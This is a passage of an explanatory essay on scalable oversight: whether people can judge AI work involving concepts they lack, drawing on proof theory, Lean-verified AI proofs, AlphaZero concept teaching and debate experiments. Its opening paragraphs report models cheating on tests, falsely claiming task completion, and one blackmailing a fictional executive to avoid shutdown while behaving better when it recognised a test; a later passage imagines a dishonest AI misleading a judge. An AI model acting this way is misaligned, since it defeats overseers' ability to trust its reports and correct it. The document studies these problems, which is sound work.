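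Models may also behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are different from tasks that people can't judge, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model that was honest on easy tasks will stay honest on hard ones.

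The evidence about the system may also become too unfamiliar for people to judge. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs to write more and more of the safety assessments that developers use to decide whether to deploy a new model. These assessments may come to rely on concepts and structures that people don't know, and on rules of thumb that an AI has learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. A judge who turned to such an assessment because she couldn't understand an AI's work would have the same problem with the assessment.

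Even an assessment that people can follow may mislead them if they count the same evidence several times. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is also one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think such shared assumptions could be hard to find, because AI systems doing research may share blind spots if they were trained on the same data.

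These problems arise even if the AI isn't deliberately misleading anyone. If it is, it might behave well on the physics problems that people can judge and badly on the others. Carlsmith accepts that his test wouldn't work on such an AI. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but it did in 13 of 180 when they suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. It had therefore behaved slightly better in the original test than it would if it took the situation to be real, and reading its internal state helped to correct that misleading result.

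### Tests where somebody knows the answer

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing these methods on tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. A novice would supervise the AI, and an expert would check whether the method had led to the right result. Nobody can make that check on the hardest tasks, because nobody has the correct answers. Researchers could also use problems that people solved after the AI's training data ended, so that they would have solutions that weren't in that data.

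Such tests can include a real concept barrier, since the novice may lack an idea that the expert has. But the idea will always be one that some human has learned, and the AI's training text probably covered it. Success would therefore be good evidence about concepts already in textbooks, but weaker evidence about an idea that only an AI has. The 2023 experiments are limited for the same reason, because GPT-4 was trained on human text.

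People could also try to understand generalisation well enough to predict it, so that nobody has to check the hardest cases directly. This would be like trusting an engineer's calculation of how a bridge will behave under an untested load. The mathematical bounds from 2025 are a step towards this, but they depend on how good the supervisor is, and a judge who lacks a concept may not know how badly she is judging.

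Developers could also move towards harder tasks in small steps, using each AI to help supervise a slightly more capable one. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in which two models of intermediate size passed labels from the smallest model to the largest. It helped with chess, made little difference on language tasks and didn't help with predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Errors can also build up over many small steps. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, and the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps all preserve it is about 60%.

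Carlsmith wants to put off the hardest judgements by having AIs begin with safety research that experiments can test, which people have a fairly good record of judging. The AIs could do a huge amount of this research, including work on generalisation and on reading internal states. People would then have better tools before they had to rely on AI for work that they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it.

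This order of research seems sensible, and it would delay when missing concepts matter most. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that difficult judgements come up even in early experimental work, because someone has to decide what the results imply about a more powerful AI. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes, but here they might come too late because developers might already have deployed the AI.

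## How much time a new concept saves: evidence from mathematics

People who hold the time view can claim that a concept only makes arguments shorter. If so, it matters how much shorter. Nobody can measure this for arguments about contracts or air conditioners, but a mathematical proof has a definite length, and logicians have worked out how long some proofs must be without certain concepts.

### Proofs without lemmas

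A *lemma* is a result that a mathematician proves along the way and can then reuse. Suppose one domino in a long row falls, and whenever a domino falls, the next one falls too. She could prove that the domino 1,048,576 places further on falls by applying this rule 1,048,576 times. Or she could apply it twice to prove a lemma that whenever a domino falls, the one two places further on also falls. She could then use that lemma twice to prove one for four places, and so on, doubling the distance each time. The 20th lemma covers 1,048,576 places, and each lemma takes two steps, so she needs 40 steps instead of more than a million.

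In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove the lemmas from any proof in *first-order logic*, the standard logic for reasoning about individual things. Apart from the names of particular things, the resulting proof uses only expressions that occur in the premises or the theorem. A judge who would consider only the ideas in the original question would need a proof like this.

In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed how much longer a proof without lemmas can be. Each built a series of theorems whose proofs grow slowly with lemmas, while the shortest proofs without them grow like a tower of powers of two. The first four towers are 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The fifth is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has nearly 20,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Each domino lemma only doubles the jump, but lemmas like Orevkov's can turn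 a jump of k places into one of 2ᵏ.

These lemmas assume only what the judge already accepts. They just shorten the argument, as the time view claims, but nobody could write out the long version.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel had stated a more general result in 1936, which logicians now call the *speed-up theorem*. He compared a system for reasoning about whole numbers with a stronger one that also covers sets of whole numbers. People can prove more theorems in the stronger system, and they can also give much shorter proofs of some theorems already provable in the weaker one. No computable formula can set a limit on how much shorter these proofs are, because the saving exceeds any such limit for infinitely many theorems.

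A sentence about itself shows how this can happen: "This sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false. So if arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the sentence is true. It can also be proved in ordinary arithmetic by ruling out every shorter proof one at a time, since there are finitely many, but any proof in ordinary arithmetic needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. In the stronger system, a mathematician can prove that arithmetic is sound and then repeat the argument that the sentence is true, all in a few pages at most.

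But the stronger system also assumes more, and someone who doubted those assumptions would have no reason to accept the short proof. Gödel's theorem therefore separates the benefit of a new idea from that of a new assumption less cleanly than the results on lemmas do.

### A curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos published a concrete example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). He defined a function f on the whole numbers from 1 upwards with three rules:

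f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

With these rules, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. The next row grows so fast that f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos then supposed that 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. It follows that f(5, 5) has D.

Most people would accept this at once, but proving it from these premises in first-order logic is much harder. The obvious proof starts at 1 and goes up one number at a time, which takes about f(5, 5) steps. There are cleverer proofs, but Boolos showed that every proof in a standard first-order system has at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

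In *second-order logic*, which also allows general statements about sets of things, the proof fits on about a page. It first defines a number as anything that belongs to every set that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. (The successor of 1 is 2, and so on.) It then shows that f, applied to numbers, always gives a number. In the first row, f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is two more than the one before. In every other row, the first value is 2, and each later value comes from applying the previous row to the value before it. So if one row contains only numbers, the next row does too, and f(5, 5) must be a number. The things with property D form a set that contains 1 and the successor of each member, so by definition every number, including f(5, 5), belongs to that set.

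Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated theorem provers could find short proofs of Boolos's inference after people had supplied a single definition. A student could learn this definition in an afternoon.

### Following a procedure and showing that it is right

None of these logicians was writing about AI, so applying their theorems to oversight goes beyond what they claimed. But the theorems help explain why a judge may need a concept even if the Church-Turing argument is correct and the slowdown is at most polynomial.

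Suppose an AI writes Boolos's short proof for a judge who knows only first-order logic. She can repeat each of the AI's steps with pencil and paper, because the proof takes only a page and each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The polynomial slowdown applies to this kind of copying, but not to showing in first-order terms that the conclusion is true, which would take longer than is physically possible. A judge may therefore be able to follow an AI's procedure quickly even when she could never finish proving, with her own concepts, that the procedure is right.

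Debate wouldn't help her if the debaters also had to stay within first-order logic. In the most favourable result for debate, the judge inspects only about log₂ s bits of a computation with s steps. But the logarithm of a tower of 65,536 twos is still a tower of 65,535 twos. Debaters who could go beyond first-order logic would do better to teach her the definition of a number.

These theorems concern worst cases, however. Statman, Orevkov and Boolos designed their examples to make the difference as large as possible, and nobody has shown that the concepts behind a typical proof, let alone a typical AI output, save nearly as much. A typical argument might be only three times as long without the concept. But the theorems do show that a judge can't always make up for a missing concept with a manageable amount of extra time.

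### Proofs that nobody can survey

The judge could let a machine check the short argument instead of learning the concept or reading the longer argument. Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them.

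The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it, meaning read it through and see that every step was correct. People who accepted it were partly relying on evidence that the computer worked, as a physicist relies on an instrument. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check that something is a proof, and doesn't affect whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians also rely on this kind of evidence when they trust long hand calculations.

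Teller's distinction seems right, but the program might still contain a mistake. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry by rewriting the whole proof in a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Experts then have to trust the kernel, which is short enough to read, instead of thousands of lines of special-purpose code.

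A much more extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in the proof assistant Lean instead of an ordinary paper. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 17 working years to read it once.

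The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that people ran several independent checkers on it, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one of these took about three minutes. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. People therefore had excellent reason to accept the theorem before anyone understood why it was true.

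Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they can compare the two proofs and perhaps see which ideas make a proof of the same theorem short enough to read. Page counts alone won't show this, because formal code is usually far longer than the prose it replaces.

### What people still have to read

A kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem that someone typed in, so people have to make sure it is the theorem they meant. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a definition only a few lines long. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. ASCII's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement. According to HeadTopics,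 Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and doesn't assume the hypothesis.

The definitions need the same care. In Mathlib, for example, 1 divided by 0 is defined as 0 because this makes the code simpler. A reader who didn't know this could misunderstand a theorem about 1/x, even though the kernel had accepted its proof.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a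 valid Lean proof of the statement. Anyone who relied on the Lean check to judge the original argument would have accepted the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced the proof in September 2026 with a paper and a Lean version. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

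A formal check is of little use to outsiders if they can't see the statement that was checked. In October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and said it had finished formalising the proof in Lean. The company withheld the 1,147-page argument while a committee of physicists examined it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critic's blog post, complains that nobody can tell from the announcement exactly what OpenAI claims to have proved.

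### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist's much lower count of 127 papers with checking code, or about 18% of the total. The figures may differ because the first is a share of main results and the second is a share of manuscripts. OpenAI acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and promises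 to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

The first corrections came within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to the same article. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

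thezvi also argues that the model must be fairly good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have turned up. This would be stronger evidence if people had read most of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

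Closer reviews do find mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that uses AI models to referee papers. OSVerify found a significant error in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the errors, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with a proof that GPT-6 Pro had repaired, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it. These results come from the system's own developers, but they are a good reason not to treat an AI reviewer's clean report as equivalent to a check by Lean.

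Specialists have examined at least one of the most important results in detail. This result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, confines the zeros of the zeta function to a strip instead of a line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported within two weeks that human experts had unpacked the proof. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the proof, believed that one of the two manuscripts was correct. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) found no completed peer review of both manuscripts as of 29 October. Alpöge's later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis implies the weaker result, but it is not evidence that the October argument is sound.

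Many other results are still unverified. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the families for new mathematical tools and lists several major proofs that it did not independently check, including one about Hilbert's tenth problem. Some manuscripts also depend on others that nobody has verified, which is how one sign error invalidated three papers.

It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from missing concepts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He may have lacked a concept, or the paper may have been badly written. Some of the tools that *What the Machine Invented* identifies are new constructions, and others are established theorems applied in new settings. Lack of time seems to be the larger problem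 so far, since experts could follow the proof about the zeta function within weeks, partly because it used techniques they knew.

### Work without a proof checker

Proof assistants also make it possible to train an AI on proofs too long for people to grade. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of mathematical olympiad proofs that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports. A proof assistant's kernel can grade formal proofs without people. This works only because mathematicians have agreed on what counts as a proof and can state the theorem exactly before anyone proves it.

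Programmers can use the same approach for some software. They could require the million-line payment program to deliver every cent that leaves one account to the account the customer named. A proof that the program meets this requirement would rule out the stolen remainders, however complicated the code was. It wouldn't rule out the program also selling customers' names, unless somebody had thought to forbid that. To rule out every perverse outcome this way, people would have to write down in advance everything they would object to.

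Most work also depends on facts about the world. A proof can show that a design for an air conditioner follows from certain laws of physics, but not that the laws are right or that the factory used the right metal. For a business plan or safety research, people don't even agree on the premises. In an interview with Scientific American about an earlier mathematics model from OpenAI, one speaker expected a more general AI's tasks to be more loosely specified and harder to judge as correct or incorrect.

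The statement being proved may also need a concept that the judge lacks. People have understood the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so they could recognise a proof of it without knowing any of the ideas that Claude used. The owner of the SmartVault also understands the sentence "the diamond is safe", but someone would have to define it in terms of the AI's model of the vault before a kernel could check a proof of it. If she can't follow that definition, she can't tell whether the proof is about her diamond or only about what the camera will show.

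## Whether people can be taught an AI's concepts

The SmartVault's owner might still learn enough to understand that definition. Most arguments about missing concepts rely on imagined cases like hers, but researchers have tried to teach real people what a neural network had learned. The most direct attempt was in chess, where machines have been stronger than people for decades.

### Finding new chess concepts

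AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for chess ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

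They didn't know in advance what the ideas would be, so they compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rejected. Each layer of the network represents a position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Many lists of weights can satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. They treated that list as a concept, something the preferred plan has more of than the rejected plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

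The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training by using positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The researchers also concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied internal patterns than grandmasters' games did. In one layer, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent patterns, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

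This search produced many candidates, including ideas that people already knew and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's test positions. This requirement alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on examples of a concept then did better on new examples than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

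To test for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the internal patterns in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of those concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the players had to work them out from the examples.

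| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king. White could then give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been in a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept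 and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. It found an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each concept counts as one result, that spread and the average gain imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain still probably isn't luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported error suggests.

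It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They had no comparison group, whereas the student networks had one that trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers to these puzzles tended to be slow, surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves and so should be harder to influence. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength.

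Even if the players learned the concepts, these may not have been very foreign to them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. A grandmaster who sees the queen sacrifice played out can explain it in terms he already knows, such as a weakened king, whereas the householder looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner had no familiar terms to explain it with.

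The experiment is still encouraging. The researchers started with numbers inside a network, without knowing what the numbers meant, and ended with lessons that seem to have helped some of the best players in the world. The blog post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this kind of work to the SmartVault problem. The method doesn't need people to label examples of a concept, so it could in principle find concepts that people couldn't have labelled.

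### Telling a patient's sex from the eye

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of a healthy retina, the back of the eye, but ophthalmologists can't. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists one network, trained on almost 1.8 million images, with a score of 0.97. This is the probability that the network correctly picks the man's eye when shown one image from each sex, so guessing would score 0.5.

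In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such networks use and teach it to doctors. They trained their own network on a few thousand images, and it scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new images. Heat maps showed that it relied mainly on the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Heat maps don't show what about those areas matters, so the researchers also altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

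From these pictures, the researchers drew up 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ, and tested them by measuring 100 images the network had not been trained on. Nine hypotheses passed, and five of those passed again on another 400 images. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels in total, with more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

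Delavari and colleagues then showed pairs of images to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images, and asked them to choose the man's eye. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, which was no better than guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Delavari and colleagues report that the ophthalmologists averaged about 74% during the practice. On a later test without feedback, the ophthalmologists did much better than before the training, with a gain of 2.63 standard deviations.

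This result is stronger than the chess result because the study involved more people and the correct answer was the patient's recorded sex rather than a network's output. But it is weaker evidence that people can learn new concepts. Any ophthalmologist already understands the sentence "The area around the optic disc is darker in men", so the doctors lacked a fact and some practice in applying it rather than a concept.

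The study also doesn't show that the network used the five differences. The researchers got ideas from the pictures and then tested whether the differences were real. The pictures could lead researchers to a true hypothesis even if the network relied mostly on something else. An earlier study, which Delavari and colleagues cite, tested about 40 measurements of the retina and combined those that differed between the sexes. The combination was 77.9% accurate, well short of the best networks. Those networks may be using differences that nobody has described yet, or they may just be better at combining many small ones.

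### Race in X-rays

Researchers had less success explaining how networks recognise race. In *Reading Race* (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which doctors could not do. On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers couldn't find an explanation. Body mass index alone gave a score of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases gave 0.61. The networks could use many different parts of the body, and they still worked on images filtered until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

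In 2024, William Lotter showed that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays affect networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in the original collections of images. He didn't claim that this fully explains the predictions. But if he is right, some of what the networks have learned is about how hospitals take X-rays, and a radiologist could learn it without new concepts about the human body.

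Failing to find an explanation is therefore weak evidence that people lack a concept. The cue may be a familiar fact in an unexpected place, or hundreds of otherwise unrelated patterns that each help the prediction a little. In the second case, there might be no single idea to teach, and people would have to learn the patterns one at a time or let a computer add them up.

### New words

Schut and colleagues taught through examples because their method doesn't describe concepts in words. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, since any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know.

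Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, developed this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people and language models have different concepts and should coin words for the ones they don't share. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to mean something definite.

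To add a word to a model's vocabulary, developers create a new entry with its own list of numbers and adjust only those numbers, using examples of what the word should mean. People can then use the word in instructions to the model. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both words stood for ideas people already had, so the experiment showed that people can teach a word to a model. Learning a word for one of the model's own concepts is harder.

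A follow-up from the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, came closer to teaching people. Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model to explain what each word meant. To check an explanation, they put it into an instruction in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This test is useful because a model could easily give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it uses the word.

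Some explanations passed the test but didn't help people. The researchers found what they call *machine-only synonyms*, words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but have much the same effect on the model. A judge who learned such a synonym could use it to control the model without understanding what it meant, much as the man in the Chinese room could write correct answers without understanding Chinese. New words could still help oversight by giving people a way to refer to a concept while they studied examples of it, though somebody would have to teach them what the words meant.

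### The concepts nobody tried to teach

Schut and colleagues looked for teachable concepts, so their success can't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable. They searched only for concepts that they could represent as weighted sums of the network's numbers, and acknowledge that AlphaZero may represent others in more complicated ways. They then kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Delavari and colleagues were likewise able to test only differences they could describe and measure.

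Many of the concepts that the filters removed may have been teachable but too familiar or too narrow to be worth teaching, so the 97.6% figure doesn't mean that people could learn only 2.4% of what AlphaZero knows. The student network was also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It had the same design as its teacher, which may have made some concepts much easier for it to learn than for a human. On the other hand, a grandmaster might understand from one remark something that the network could learn only from many examples.

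Researchers could get a fairer estimate by taking a random sample of an AI's decisions, identifying the concepts behind each one, and reporting how often they failed to teach those concepts. The sample would need to be large. Even if the 13 chess concepts had been chosen at random and the grandmasters had learned all of them, a fifth of AlphaZero's concepts could still be unlearnable. If a fifth were, a random sample of 13 would contain only learnable concepts about 5% of the time.

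The two lower scores are also far from enough to show that people can't learn a concept. The grandmasters had only four practice puzzles for each concept and a fixed amount of time, and Schut and colleagues think that unlimited time might produce deeper insights.

Even a good estimate of how teachable an AI's concepts are on average might not be enough for oversight. A judge needs the particular concepts that matter for the output she is judging, and training could make those harder to teach than a random sample. If people reject every bad plan they understand, the bad plans that still earn a reward will be the ones that depend on concepts they haven't learned.

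The experiments also provide little evidence about how much effort explanation takes, which ARC expects to be the main obstacle. Teaching the ophthalmologists took only 15 minutes, but the researchers first had to train a network, study its behaviour and measure 500 more images to find five differences to teach.

### Using a concept and catching its misuse

A judge also has to decide whether a proposal is sound when it may only look like a good use of the concept. The grandmasters didn't have to do this, since their task was to find good moves in positions that the researchers had chosen because the concept applied.

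Suppose a grandmaster has learned from AlphaZero that giving up the queen can be worthwhile for a long-term advantage. A dishonest AI then recommends the same sacrifice in a position where it fails because a black pawn hasn't moved. Before the lesson, he would probably have rejected the move because it breaks a basic principle of chess. Now it looks like the idea he studied, so the lesson has made him easier to fool unless he also learned why the pawn matters.

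The same could happen with the eye images. If someone darkened the area around the optic disc in a photograph of a woman's eye, an untrained ophthalmologist would still be guessing, but a trained one would be more likely to say the eye was a man's.

Researchers could test whether learning a concept improves players' judgement by showing them a mixture of AlphaZero's real plans and similar plans that fail for a reason connected with the concept. Suppose half the plans are good, and players accept 30% of both good and bad plans before the lesson and 70% of both afterwards. They accept more of the good plans, but their verdicts are still right only half the time. Schut and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem because all their puzzles were real examples of the concept.

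Learning to use a concept should still help a judge, even if it isn't enough. A grandmaster who understands the sacrifice can see the flaw once someone points to the pawn. Like the reviewer of the million-line program, he needs help to find the flaw but not to understand it.

Better lessons might also teach him when the idea fails. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A player could then try the sacrifice with the pawn in both places and discover why it works in only one. If the AI he was judging were also his teacher, it might avoid the replies that would expose its mistake. In chess, though, he could get those replies from another program.

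## Whether AI help makes up for missing knowledge

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas before being tested on new puzzles. People judging an AI's work often won't get to study first, and will have to rely on what an AI assistant, or two AIs in a debate, can tell them about the case. To find out how well this works, researchers have put judges at a disadvantage, offered them help, and measured how much of the lost accuracy the help restores.

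A test can show different things depending on what the judge lacks. If researchers hide a story from the judge and ask her about its plot, she lacks only facts she could learn by reading it, so the test simulates a lack of time. If they ask her about organic chemistry, she may also lack concepts.

### Judges without the time or the text

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed tests in which a novice supervises an AI and an expert checks the result. She called this *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between the novice's and the expert's. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the experts.

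In their five-minute reading task, four people got 49% right on their own and 77% when they could chat with a language model that had the story. The model alone got 59%, or 67% with more careful prompting. People with unlimited time score about 94%, so the help recovered more than 60% of what the time limit had cost. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text, which let them check an answer without reading everything. (Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89% without help.)

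Debate looked less useful at first. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Some workers also saw quotations that human writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the quotations and the writers' arguments. Workers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

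The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added rebuttals, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

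Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with a different design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges read only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software marked as genuine, never the story itself. The judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

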